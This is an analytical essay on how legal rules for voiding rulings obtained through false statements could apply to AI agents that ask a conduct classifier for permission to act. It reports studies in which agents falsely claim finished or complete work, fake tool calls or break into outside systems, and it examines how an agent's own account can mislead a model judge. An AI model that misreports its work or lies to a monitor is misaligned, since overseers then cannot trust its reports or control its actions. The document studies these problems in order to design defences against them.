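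The taxpayer's honesty probably makes no difference. New Zealand's *Tax Administration Act 1994* has a parallel rule on financial arrangements that covers material misrepresentations and omissions "whether intentional or not", and section 91EB also seems to depend on what was material.

### Asking what the holder knew

The EU's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013*, has a general rule that depends on fault and a stricter one for tariff rulings. Under Article 27, customs must annul a decision in the holder's favour if three conditions are all met:

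1. the decision rested on incorrect or incomplete information;
2. the holder knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the information was incorrect or incomplete;
3. the decision would have been different if the information had been correct and complete.

Annulment normally applies from the date the decision took effect. In the earlier notation, the last condition is C(ŝ, a) ≠ C(s, a), meaning the reported facts and the true ones produce different verdicts. This is narrower than New Zealand's test, which requires only that they could produce different verdicts.

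The case for considering fault is that a careful holder may have made commitments based on the decision, and can't guard against an error it had no reasonable way to detect. Considering fault also gives holders a reason to check their facts, since checking can keep the decision from being overturned later.

Article 34 removes this protection for binding tariff information, the advance ruling an importer can get on how customs will classify its goods. Customs must annul such a ruling if it rests on inaccurate or incomplete information from the applicant, even if the error was innocent. This is probably because the importer has the goods, while customs may have little more than a description. An uncorrected mistake would also let one importer pay less duty than its competitors on the same product.

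An authority ruling on an agent's plans would usually be in the same position as customs, because the agent can see the folder and the authority has only the agent's description. Article 34 is therefore the closer model of the two. (Both articles belong to the 2013 code. In the European Parliament's *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* (2024), Parliament adopted its position on a proposal to replace that code.)

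### Good faith and time to unwind

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services gives advisory opinions on whether health care business arrangements would break certain fraud and abuse laws, such as the ban on paying for patient referrals. Under eCFR's *Rescission, termination or modification* (1998), the OIG can rescind an opinion, cancelling it back to the day of issue, only if the requester didn't fully and accurately disclose the relevant and material facts. Terminating or modifying an opinion affects only the future, and the OIG won't proceed against a requester that promptly and in good faith stops or adjusts what it was doing.

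In its preamble to the rules, *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1998), the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) answers commenters who feared that a power to withdraw opinions would defeat the purpose of asking for one. The OIG says it weighed the requester's interest in finality against the government's interest in protecting the integrity of its programmes. When it terminates an opinion, it therefore gives the requester a reasonable time to unwind the arrangement, possibly years for a complex business, and the requester stays protected during that time. A requester that withheld material information or gave untruthful information gets no such period.

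In the preamble, the OIG also says it will reserve rescission for undisclosed or misstated facts that the requester "knew, or should have known, were relevant and material". Read literally, this test depends on whether the requester knew that the fact mattered, while the test in Article 27 of the EU code depends on whether the holder knew that the information was wrong. An agent that honestly misremembers who created scratch-07 still knows that the answer matters, so the preamble's test may not protect it.

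The OIG's recent opinions are stricter still. *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 26-16* (2026) allows a health centre to give free fruit and vegetables to fifty patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. The OIG did not investigate the facts, and it states that the opinion is "without force and effect" if material facts "have not been disclosed, have been misrepresented, or change". This works much like non-application in New Zealand, and the requester's state of mind is irrelevant.

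### The duty to volunteer facts

In the English case *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), underwriting agents at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, argued unsuccessfully that the tax authority had led them to expect that it would tax the index-linked gains on certain bonds as capital rather than income. Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer who wants to hold the authority to its word must put all his cards "face upwards on the table", which means giving full details of the transaction, making it plain that he wants a considered ruling, and saying how he intends to use it. The authority's answer must also be clear and unqualified.

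Bingham reasoned that fairness applies to both sides. It can be unfair for an authority to go back on its word, but the authority is entitled to openness from the taxpayer. On this view, a taxpayer who withheld an important fact never gained any protection.

The duty to disclose applies even when the authority doesn't ask the right question. Under the OIG's rules, set out in Lexaris' *42 CFR Part 1008*, the requester has "an affirmative obligation to make full and true disclosure", although answering the OIG's suggested questions is voluntary. Inland Revenue says New Zealand applicants must also provide all material facts.

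This duty needs some adjustment for agents. An agent may have read thousands of files during a task and could technically disclose a nightly backup job by attaching a log where nobody would notice it. A rulings body could copy the IRS's requirement that an unfavourable fact appear in the taxpayer's own analysis as well as in the attachments.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Must the fact have been controlling? | Does fault matter? | When does protection end? | Can third parties rely on the ruling? |
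|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, section 104 | The falsehood must have obtained the ruling | Yes for fraud, unclear for misrepresentation | From the start, once the authority makes an order | No |
| New Zealand, section 91EB | It must be capable of changing the outcome | Probably not | From the start if the application was wrong, otherwise from the change | Only under a product ruling |
| EU, Article 27 | Yes | Yes | Normally from the date the decision took effect | Article 27 doesn't say |
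| EU, Article 34 | The ruling must rest on the wrong information | No | From the start | No |
| US, 42 CFR Part 1008 | It must be relevant and material | Partly | From the date of issue if rescinded, otherwise from termination | No |

Most of these systems avoid the problem of third parties by not letting them rely on the ruling. An Indian advance ruling binds only the applicant and the tax officers dealing with that applicant (section 103), and binding tariff information binds only customs and the holder. Under the OIG's rules, a third party can't even use an opinion as evidence that it obeyed the law.

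New Zealand's product rulings are an exception. They give certainty to people who buy a particular product, such as an investment, based on facts that someone else supplied. The same test of material difference applies, so if the product differs materially from its description, the buyers lose their protection too, even if they were honest.

Another US scheme takes some account of third parties. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives opinions on a separate law about doctors who refer patients to businesses they have a financial interest in. According to FindLaw's *CMS' right to rescind advisory opinions* (2025), CMS won't proceed against the requester over anything that the requester and "the involved parties" did in good faith reliance on CMS's advice. But that promise names only the requester and holds only if the requester gave a full and accurate account.

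The equivalent third party for scratch-07 might be a storage company that carries out the deletion after seeing the agent's ruling. Under most of these rules, the company would have no protection of its own. It could ask for a ruling in its own name, or have the operator promise to cover its losses. With a conditional ruling, it would at least know which facts to check first.

### Four versions of the folder

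Each version starts with a ruling that the deletion is permitted and ends with the owner's claim.

- The lie: the agent knows that another team created the folder, and says that it did so itself.
- The mistake: the agent confuses the folder with a similar one that it created last week.
- The omission: the agent knows that a nightly backup job writes to the folder but doesn't mention it, and the classifier never asks about automated jobs.
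- The change: everything the agent says is true, but another team starts saving files to the folder after the ruling and before the deletion.

| Rule | Lie | Mistake | Omission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, section 104 | Void | Void if innocent misrepresentation counts | Void if silence amounts to suppression | Not void, but no longer binding |
| New Zealand, section 91EB | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply after the change |
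| EU, Article 27 | Annulled | Stands if the agent took reasonable care | Stands unless the agent should have known that its account was incomplete | Stands until customs revokes it |
| EU, Article 34 | Annulled | Annulled | Annulled | Stands, but doesn't cover the changed case |
| US, 42 CFR Part 1008 | Rescinded | Probably rescinded | Rescinded if the agent should have known that the job mattered | No protection after the change |

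Under every rule, a holder who lied loses the ruling's protection. Facts that change after the ruling are nearly as simple to handle. Under Indian law, a ruling stops binding when the facts behind it change (section 103), and under the EU code, an importer must show that its goods match the ruling's description in every respect. The EU's general rule is the exception because it deals with changed circumstances by revoking the decision for the future. The holder must report the change, but an agent that never looked at the folder again would have nothing to report. A system for agents should avoid this gap, because the facts can change within ten minutes.

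*MFK* would also leave the operator unprotected in the omission case, because the agent knew about the backup job and didn't mention it. The rules differ mainly on honest mistakes, where Article 27 would let a careful operator keep its ruling and the other rules mostly would not.

Article 27's leniency is harder to justify for agents than for importers. When customs honours a decision based on an innocent error, the loss usually falls on public funds, and a public authority made the decision. If a ruling on scratch-07 survived the agent's mistake and blocked the owner's claim, the loss would fall on the owner, who neither made the false statement nor issued the ruling. The OIG's opinions bind only its own department and leave other agencies free to act. A ruling for an agent could likewise protect the operator from the rulings body's penalties if the mistake was made in good faith, without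 affecting the owner's claim.

### Whether the agent's mistake is the operator's

None of these laws specifies what happens if software supplies the false fact. The closest guidance is in the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) rules on who must sign a request. A lawyer can submit the request, but the client must certify the facts. If the client is a company, its chief executive or a comparable officer must sign. The OIG argued that this gives requesters a reason to research their arrangements thoroughly before asking. By analogy, an operator shouldn't be able to keep a ruling by saying that only its agent got the facts wrong.

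There is a good argument for treating the agent's mistake as the operator's when deciding whether the ruling still applies. The operator chose the agent, gave it access to the storage system and benefits from the deletion, while the folder's owner did none of these. The operator also keeps whatever defence it would have had without a ruling, so losing the ruling is not a punishment. If the underlying rule punishes only deliberate wrongdoing, an honest mistake still counts in the operator's favour. Similarly, the OIG says that failing to get a favourable opinion doesn't make an arrangement illegal, because the ban on paying for referrals still requires proof of intent.

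The argument is much weaker for consequences beyond losing the ruling, such as a fine or a ban on further requests. If an attacker planted a forged ownership record and the operator had taken reasonable precautions, a fine would punish the operator for being a victim. Those consequences should depend on what the operator itself did, including how it set up and supervised the agent.

Agents also pass on facts from others. The health centre in the 2026 opinion certified that the company running its vouchers had "represented and warranted" that it checked receipts and trained cashiers, and the OIG counted these safeguards in the centre's favour. If the company was lying, the centre's statement was still true as a report of what the company had said. But the opinion loses its force if material facts "have been misrepresented", and the OIG does not say by whom. An operator whose agent repeats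 another agent's false claim should probably expect the ruling to lose its force too.

### What "knew" means for a model

Applying a rule like Article 27 requires deciding what the agent knew. Asking the agent afterwards is unreliable because its answer is another self-report. A more practical test is whether the agent read the relevant fact during the task. If the transcript contains a log entry naming another team as the folder's creator, the ruling should treat the agent as having known who created it.

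This test is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. A model may read a line among thousands and not use it, and it would be odd to call that lying. But the operator can keep transcripts and a court can read them, whereas neither can easily establish what a model believed. The test is fair enough for deciding whether a ruling survives, but calling a false statement deliberate should take more evidence.

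"Should have known" is easier to apply. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. Let v be the cost of a check, d the share of false statements it would expose, p the probability that the statement is true and H the harm if it is false. The agent should then have checked if

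v < d(1 − p)H

In the running example, p is 0.95 and H is $1,000, and the creation log exposes thirty of the fifty false assurances, so d is 0.6. A careful agent would therefore search the log if the search costs less than $30. Even a perfect check would be worth only $50, so the agent needn't interview five teams at $100 each. This assumes that the agent can roughly estimate p and H, which may be optimistic.

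An operator could also split knowledge between agents. One agent might read the ownership records while another, which has never seen them, asks for the ruling. If the law counted only what the second agent had read, the operator could protect itself by keeping that agent ignorant. It would be better to treat all of an operator's agents working on the same task as one agent that knows whatever any of them has read.

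### When the classifier didn't ask

*MFK* and the OIG's rules put the duty to disclose on the requester. The OIG's reason is that arrangements vary too much for it to list in advance everything a particular requester should submit, so it offers preliminary questions and can ask for more later.

EU customs law sometimes makes an authority bear the cost of its own mistake. Under Article 119 of the customs code, quoted in an EU judgment published by Sdu, customs must repay or remit duty if its own error made the original bill too low, provided the importer acted in good faith and could not reasonably have detected the error. The rule covers an authority's mistakes, not an importer's omissions, but a classifier that overlooks an obvious question has arguably made a mistake too.

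The case for sharing the loss is stronger for a classifier than for the OIG. The classifier has the rule, can identify which facts would reverse its verdict, and can question the agent about them in seconds. Suppose the company's policy treats a scheduled job as a user, but the agent has never seen the policy and takes "user" to mean a person. The agent would have no reason to mention the backup job, but one question would bring it up. The body running the classifier could then pay some or all of the owner's $1,000 loss.

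If the loss is shared, an agent might say as little as possible and leave out facts the classifier didn't ask about. The rulings body could limit this by publishing a standard list of questions, including one about automated jobs. If the agent answered a listed question wrongly, the operator would bear the loss. If the list left out a fact that the rule depends on, the rulings body would bear at least part of the loss, unless the agent knew the fact and could see that it mattered. In that case the operator should bear all of it.

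## Whether self-reports mislead model judges, and how often they are false

The argument for hiding an agent's account from a classifier assumes that reading it would make the verdicts worse. If that rarely happens, hiding the account discards information, but if it happens often, ruling on the facts as stated is unsafe. Anthropic's comparison of inputs doesn't settle this, because it added the agent's messages and the tool output together. The best evidence comes from a related task, in which a model judges whether an agent's finished work succeeded.

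### A randomised test on coding patches

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they read the agent's own report. The agents wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set for coding agents. Each project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The judges read the issue and the patch but couldn't run the code.

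Li took 21 agent configurations and 100 issues, which gave 2,100 pairs of an agent and an issue. For each pair, every judge ruled on the patch three times, in random order:

1. with no message from the agent;
2. with the agent's final message about that patch;
3. with a final message that the same agent had written about a different issue.

The unrelated message is a placebo that would show whether judges become more lenient after reading any message from the agent. Because the comparisons are within the same agent and issue, differences in agent strength or issue difficulty can't explain the result.

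With three judges, this came to 18,900 requests, nearly all of which produced a usable verdict. Li had predicted that the agent's message would raise false acceptance, the share of failed patches that a judge accepts. (For a conduct classifier, the equivalent is the false-negative rate.) The changes below are in percentage points, compared with showing the patch alone:

| Judge | Failed patches | Change in false acceptance | 95% interval | Change in correct acceptance |
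|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 819 | −1.47 | −4.16 to +0.99 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 821 | −0.49 | −2.84 to +1.67 | −0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 821 | +0.61 | −1.83 to +3.51 | −0.39 |

None of the three judges showed any sign of the predicted increase in false acceptance, and every p-value was 1.0 after adjustment for testing three judges. The placebo made no detectable difference either. The intervals are consistent with a small average increase, but not with one of more than about 3.5 points.

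The judges didn't recognise good patches any more often when they had the agent's message (last column), so in this test the message did no harm, but they would have recognised as many without it. It may not have helped because it described a patch that the judges could already read, or because agents may report success whether or not they have succeeded, in which case the report is no evidence either way. Li didn't test these explanations.

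In Li's main analysis, judges saw only the patches, without the agent's message. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each still accepted about 66 percent of a typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 percent. After allowing for which issues each agent had failed, false acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. A capable agent's work can therefore mislead a judge without any explanation, which weakens the case for withholding the message as a complete defence.

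An average effect near zero could also hide differences between agents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, the average effect of the message ranged from a 20-point fall in false acceptance for one agent to an 11-point rise for another. Li treats this as exploratory because each agent had few failed patches and the other two judges showed no such pattern. But an operator usually runs only one or two agents, and the average over 21 may not hold for those.

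The results also warrant caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and the test covers only coding patches and one short prompt. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable partway through, and its partial results don't count towards the main test. Li fixed the plan in advance, but in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

The project tests are an imperfect measure of success too. Li had a separate model review 175 patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, and the model disagreed with the tests on 41. Two people are due to review 489 patches without seeing the test results, but neither had labeled any when Li last revised the paper. Errors in the test results would affect the patch-only and message versions alike, so they are a bigger problem for the overall error rates than for the comparison between versions.

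### Ordinary reports and persuasive ones

In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), by contrast, judges shown an agent's persuasive reasoning overrated its success at web tasks by about 20 points.

The obvious explanation for the difference between the two results is that Li used ordinary messages the agents had written in the course of their work, whereas the web study used reasoning meant to persuade. The web study provides direct evidence for part of this, because its persuasive agent received much higher ratings than an agent that reasoned plainly and had almost the same real success rate. But nobody has shown Li's judges a persuasive report about a patch, so it remains a conjecture that such a report would have changed Li's result.

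Li's judges could inspect the work, but the judges in the web study also saw the agent's actions and screenshots of the pages. The relevant difference may be that a patch contains the whole proposed change, while screenshots may leave it unclear whether a booking went through, and the agent's account could then fill the gap. This is also conjecture. The closest test is by Wu and colleagues, whose approving model did better with the dialogue when it couldn't see a command's effects and slightly worse with it when it could. Their dialogue included the user's messages, though, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of what the agent said.

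The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Li's judges read one final message, while those in the web study read the reasoning behind every step. The web study's judges in this comparison, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, were also older models than Li's. No experiment separates the effects of these differences.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a case in between. Agents handled customer-service requests, such as flight changes and refunds, in a simulation called tau2-bench. The agents' closing messages were ordinary, but the judges could read only the conversation and the tool output, not the final state of the database. Advani scored how well judges distinguished real successes from "false successes", in which the agent claims to have done something that the database shows it didn't do. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

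| Judge | With the closing message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

Four of the five judges did better without the message, but chance could explain all of these differences. Each score rests on only about 200 conversations, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.08 by a standard approximation. The judges did badly either way. Telling them exactly what the task required didn't help, presumably because they still couldn't look in the database.

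Advani's judges were far more likely to mark a failed run as failed if the agent had admitted failure than if it had claimed success. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions as confident claims of completion, and roughly 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts flipped. These results fit the view that wording matters when the judge has little other evidence. They also support treating admissions differently from assurances, since the admissions were correct and helped the judges identify failures.

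*Gaming the Judge* gives another reason not to discard everything the agent says. When the researchers withheld agents' honest reasoning, many judges recognised fewer of the real successes, by up to 13 points. Withholding reasoning therefore involves a trade-off on web tasks, whereas Li found none on patches. An operator that hides the agent's account may lose useful evidence, and needs to measure the loss on its own tasks.

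### How often the reports are false

A judge that believes whatever agents say does little harm if agents nearly always tell the truth, so it is useful to know the share of claims that are false, which is 1 − p in the notation of the abstention rule. Few studies report this share directly, but two give enough detail to estimate it.

In Advani's customer-service data, 616 of 9,876 runs ended in a false success and another 8,146 succeeded. If the agent claimed success in every successful run, about 7 percent of its success claims were false, and p was about 0.93. False successes made up about 10 percent of all runs in the airline and retail tasks but only 0.4 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This difference is consistent with agents making fewer false claims when someone can check them, but Advani warns that one telecom domain isn't enough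 to show it.

The second estimate is much worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve current models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window. A program then checked the agent's tool calls to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as read if even one distinctive line from it had reached the agent.

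In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It admitted this in 152 runs, said nothing about it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. It read at least part of every file in the other 366 runs, so at most 366 of its claims of a complete review can have been true. At least 53 percent of those claims were therefore false, so p is at most 0.47.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of those defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. When they left files unread, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead.

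These rates come from tasks that the researchers made demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They used only five scenarios, which they designed mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. A language model also decided whether each report claimed a complete review, though it had a list of the files the agent did and didn't open.

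With the costs in the running example, the classifier should abstain when p is between 0.2 and 0.98. Both estimates, 0.93 and 0.47, are in that range, so the operator doesn't need to know which is more accurate to conclude that the agent's word alone isn't enough.

False claims of this kind are also unusually easy to catch. An agent that says it read a file it never opened contradicts its own tool record, so a program can refute the claim without outside evidence. The operator could hardly call such a statement an innocent mistake under the test of knowledge proposed earlier, which is based on what the transcript contains. A claim like "Nobody else uses this folder" is harder to check, because the transcript may contain no evidence about it.

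Even the tool record needs protection, because agents can fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Ten claimed fixes

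The most alarming result comes from the smallest study. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten announcements on a platform they run for AI agents. Each announcement claimed that somebody had fixed a particular defect in a particular file. Four of the ten fixes were not in the named files.

However, none of the four fixes was clearly missing. Two were in a different file from the one named, and one was in a file with the right name but in another directory. In the fourth case, the relevant code was present, and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce their own finding that it had failed. Even if all four count as failures, ten claims is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 12 to 74 percent.

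They also checked whether somebody had modified each file at or after the time of the announcement, and three files failed. But a truthful announcement normally follows the fix, so an honest claim could easily fail this check. The claimant's identity is also a problem, because the human author operated the account that made the announcements. The authors also ran the checks themselves. The case shows how a definite claim can fail a simple check, but it is too weak to support any estimate of how often AI agents lie.

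The wrong-file errors are still relevant to conduct classifiers. Naming the wrong file doesn't harm the software's users if the agent has fixed the defect. But an agent that created scratch-06 and asks to delete scratch-07 has made an equally small mistake, and it could destroy another team's work. A rate of false statements is therefore a poor measure of risk unless it counts false controlling facts separately.

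### Figures that are easily mistaken for rates

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's report and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success accounted for 69.3 percent of these cases. In one, the agent said it had repaired a database's setup, but its code discarded every instruction that would have done so. The 69.3 percent is a share of reports already known to be faulty, so it does not show how common faulty reports are.

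Smyth and colleagues also quote Tang and colleagues, who looked at 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the misaligned behaviour. That figure is not the share of sessions that contained an inaccurate self-report.

AI companies also track the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues cite no rates from the cards. Their own measurements concern completed work, as do those of Advani and of Lei and Lei. None of them gives a rate for false claims of authority,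 such as "the user approved this deletion", which would matter more to a permission gate.

In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), by contrast, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, didn't hide a failure in any of 36 runs on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. When its instructions included a request to say so if the tests couldn't all pass, it reported the failure in all twelve runs. Without that request, it declared the task done in four of twelve runs, but still disclosed the failure each time. The tasks were simple, each with one visible contradiction, and with only 36 runs the true rate of hidden failure could be as high as 8 percent. Still, the pilot shows that false reports aren't inevitable, and that a plain request for candour may be worth including in an agent's instructions.

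### Judging success and judging permission

The judges in these studies decided whether work had succeeded, usually with some of the work in front of them. None of the studies measures how judges decide whether an action was permitted when the answer depends on a fact only the agent can see. A classifier ruling on scratch-07 may have only the command and the agent's statement that it created the folder.

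The difference could be large. In Li's test, the judge could reach a verdict without the agent's report. In the folder case, the rule makes the verdict depend on the fact that the agent asserts, so the effect of the statement could be anywhere from zero to 100 points, depending on how the classifier is instructed to treat unconfirmed facts. The timing also differs, because the agents in these studies were mostly describing finished work, while an agent asking for permission is trying to get something by what it says.

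Li's design would adapt well to the missing experiment. Researchers could set up several hundred folders, half of them created by the agent, and have a classifier rule on each deletion three times: with the command alone, with the agent's statement that it created the folder, and with a placebo, such as a statement about the folder's size. They could then repeat the test with the storage service's creation log available to the classifier. They should report false negatives and false positives separately, since a classifier that accepts every claim would still be right on the half of the test where the agent's claim is true.

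The comparison with the log would help a designer most. If false statements stop getting deletions approved once the classifier can read the log, there is little reason to hide the agent's account, and the classifier can also use the agent's admissions and pointers to evidence. If false statements still get some deletions approved, the classifier should receive the log without the agent's commentary, even though it would then have to find the relevant entry itself.

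## Whether the threat of losing a ruling makes an agent truthful

Under the tax model, a requester can act on a ruling based on facts it supplied itself, because the authority can revoke the ruling if those facts prove false. This threat keeps a requester honest only if it expects to lose more by lying than it would gain.

### What voiding takes from a liar

Suppose a requester would gain g from a forbidden act. With probability q, somebody discovers the act and the requester faces a sanction S, such as damages owed to the folder's owner. A valid ruling would protect the requester from S.

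If a ruling survives a false statement, lying is free. If the false statement voids the ruling, the liar expects to lose qS, which is what it would have expected to lose by acting without a ruling. Voiding therefore restores the old deterrent and adds nothing to it. When qS is less than g, the law needs a separate penalty P for the false statement itself, as the US perjury declaration provides. Lying stops being profitable when

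q(S + P) ≥ g

so P must be at least g/q − S. With g = 10, q = 0.2 and S = 30, the requester's choices look like this:

| What the requester does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Gives up the act | 0 |
| Acts without asking for a ruling | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Lies, and the ruling survives | 10 |
| Lies, and the ruling is void | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Lies, the ruling is void, and P = 20 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Voiding costs the liar 6 and fails to deter it. A penalty of 20 brings the expected loss up to 10, the break-even point.

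The second row shows a problem for any system of voluntary rulings. A penalty on false statements makes lying unattractive, but the requester can still delete the folder without requesting a ruling and expect to gain 4. To deter this, the law would have to raise S to 50, or someone would have to discover one forbidden act in three. A permission gate prevents it because the act can't run without a verdict, so the requester must either lie or give up. This makes the penalty more useful at a gate, even though a gate offers no protection that could be withdrawn.

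### What strict voiding costs an honest requester

Taxpayers generally ask for rulings because they want certainty, according to the IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004). Strict voiding, which cancels a ruling even if the mistake was innocent, removes part of that certainty.

In the scratch-07 case, voiding the ruling if the agent's statements are false removes nearly all of the ruling's value. The company's rule is clear, and the only doubt is about who created the folder and who uses it. If the agent's statements are true, the deletion is permitted and the operator hardly needs protection. If they are false, the ruling is void and doesn't protect the operator. A ruling with this condition is valuable mainly when the rule itself is in doubt.

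Let V be the value of that protection against legal doubt, k the cost of asking, and e the chance that an honest requester gets a controlling fact wrong. If the penalty also applies to honest mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when

(1 − e)V − eqP > k

With V = 3 and k = 2, and q and P as before, voiding alone discourages an honest operator once its agent is wrong more than a third of the time. Adding the penalty lowers that limit to one in seven. An operator whose agent is wrong 7 percent of the time, as in the estimate from Advani's customer-service data, would still ask. One whose agent did as badly as those in the demanding file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues would stay away. (V and k are invented, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.)

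Some evidence suggests that requesters are easily deterred. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that US letter rulings fell from 5,782 in 1981 to 1,436 in 2007. In 2007 taxpayers also filed 79,479 appeals within the IRS and 30,869 court cases, so they plainly had disputes to settle. The fee doesn't explain the low numbers, because rulings were already comparatively few before the IRS began charging in 1987.

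Givati's explanation is that requesting a ruling is usually bad strategy. The IRS audited about 1 percent of returns, but it considers every ruling request, and the taxpayer identifies the doubtful issue in the request. Requests also go to specialists at the national office, who make fewer mistakes than local examiners. A taxpayer prefers the examiners because it can keep quiet about mistakes in its favour and appeal the others. A ruling does protect against penalties, but Givati thinks this is worth little when the taxpayer's reading of an ambiguous law is defensible.

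The comparison with appeals is rough because many appeals depend on facts, while the IRS refuses to rule on many factual questions, which keeps the number of rulings down regardless of how many taxpayers want. Still, if requesters already see little advantage in asking, the added risk of losing the ruling over an innocent mistake should discourage more of them. The threat of losing a ruling also can't be stronger than the ruling is valuable, so if Givati is right that many taxpayers can do without one, the threat would be weak for many of them.

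One remedy is to void the ruling whenever a controlling fact is false but impose P only for deliberate lies. This removes the term eqP for honest requesters and leaves the expected loss for liars unchanged, but it is difficult to prove that an agent lied.

### Random audits and full checks

The condition also shows how many requests the authority must check. The standard economic model of this choice comes from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). One party, such as a firm, has an uncertain income that only it can observe. The other party, such as an investor, can learn the income only through a paid audit. They agree in advance on how much the firm will pay the investor and when an audit will take place.

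Townsend first assumes that each level of income either always leads to an audit or never does. The firm must then pay the same amount whenever it isn't audited, because if the payment varied with its unchecked report, it would report whatever cost it least. Under his assumptions, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, with a fixed payment when income is high and an audit when the firm says it can't pay.

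By the same reasoning, a classifier that neither checks a statement nor penalises it later shouldn't let the statement change the verdict. It should check claims that would benefit the agent, such as "I created this folder", but needn't check an admission that another team created it.

Townsend then considers random audits and gives an example in which they leave both parties better off. A firm with a high income might claim a low one to pay less. If an audit that exposes the lie leaves the firm with nothing, the firm will stay honest even when an audit isn't certain, so the parties can audit less often and share the savings. Townsend adds that the audit rate could apparently fall almost to zero if the punishment could be made severe enough. He doesn't work out the best random scheme in general, and he assumes that audits are always accurate.

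For a conduct classifier, it matters whether the check comes before or after the act. A later check must satisfy the condition above, so the share of requests to check is at least g/(S + P). A check before the act also stops the act from running. The liar then loses g as well as paying P, but it never owes S, because there is no forbidden act to sanction. The necessary share becomes g/(g + P). With g = 10, and assuming that every check exposes the lie:

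| What the requester can lose | Share to check afterwards | Share to check before the act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No share is enough | 100% |
| S = 30 | 33% | 100% |
| S = 30 and P = 20 | 20% | 33% |
| S = 30 and P = 90 | 8% | 10% |

Random audits therefore save money only if the requester has something to lose. Full checks before the act work even if it doesn't, because they deny it the permission it is lying to get. They also catch honest mistakes, which random audits mostly miss.

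Random audits suit checks that take a lot of work, such as interviewing five teams, provided that the operator can pay the penalty and the act is reversible. The selection must also be unpredictable, because an agent that could work out which requests the authority would audit could lie in all the others. Townsend imagines a machine or an urn that both parties know will produce audits at the agreed rate.

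### When a check exposes only the bigger lies

Many real checks reveal less than Townsend's audits, which reveal everything. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study a case in which what a party can say depends on what is true about it. The party can tell some lies, but not those it couldn't sustain.

Green and Laffont ask when the "revelation principle" still holds with partial verification. This standard result in economics says that any outcome a set of rules can achieve can also be achieved by rules that give everyone reason to tell the truth, so a designer can consider only truthful systems. They show that with partial verification the principle depends on a condition about who can pass for whom. If A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A must be able to pass for C.

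Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example of how the principle fails, and the example fits folders well. Suppose a company wants to let agents delete any folder unused for at least 60 days. Three agents ask about folders unused for 30, 60 and 90 days. The usage records are patchy, so a check catches an agent that overstates the period by 60 days but not one that overstates it by 30.

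If the classifier permits deletion on a claim of 60 days, the agent with the 30-day folder makes that claim and gets permission. If the classifier requires a claim of 90 days, the agent with the 60-day folder can falsely claim 90 and get permission, while the agent with the 30-day folder can't. The company then gets exactly the deletions it wanted, but only because one agent lies. No system whose verdict depends on the claim alone can produce this result when all three agents tell the truth.

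A strict rule against false statements would do harm here because it would threaten an agent that has the 60-day folder, which the company wanted to let agents delete. Strausz's solution separates the claim from the evidence. The agent can truthfully say "60 days", and the classifier then applies the test that a claim of 90 days would have to pass. The 60-day folder passes that test and the 30-day folder fails.

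How often this matters is uncertain. The condition always holds when there are only two possibilities, such as having created the folder or not. But Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the condition may be too restrictive, and Strausz credits them with natural examples that violate it. Facts that come in degrees, such as how long a folder has been idle or how many people use it, seem most likely to violate it.

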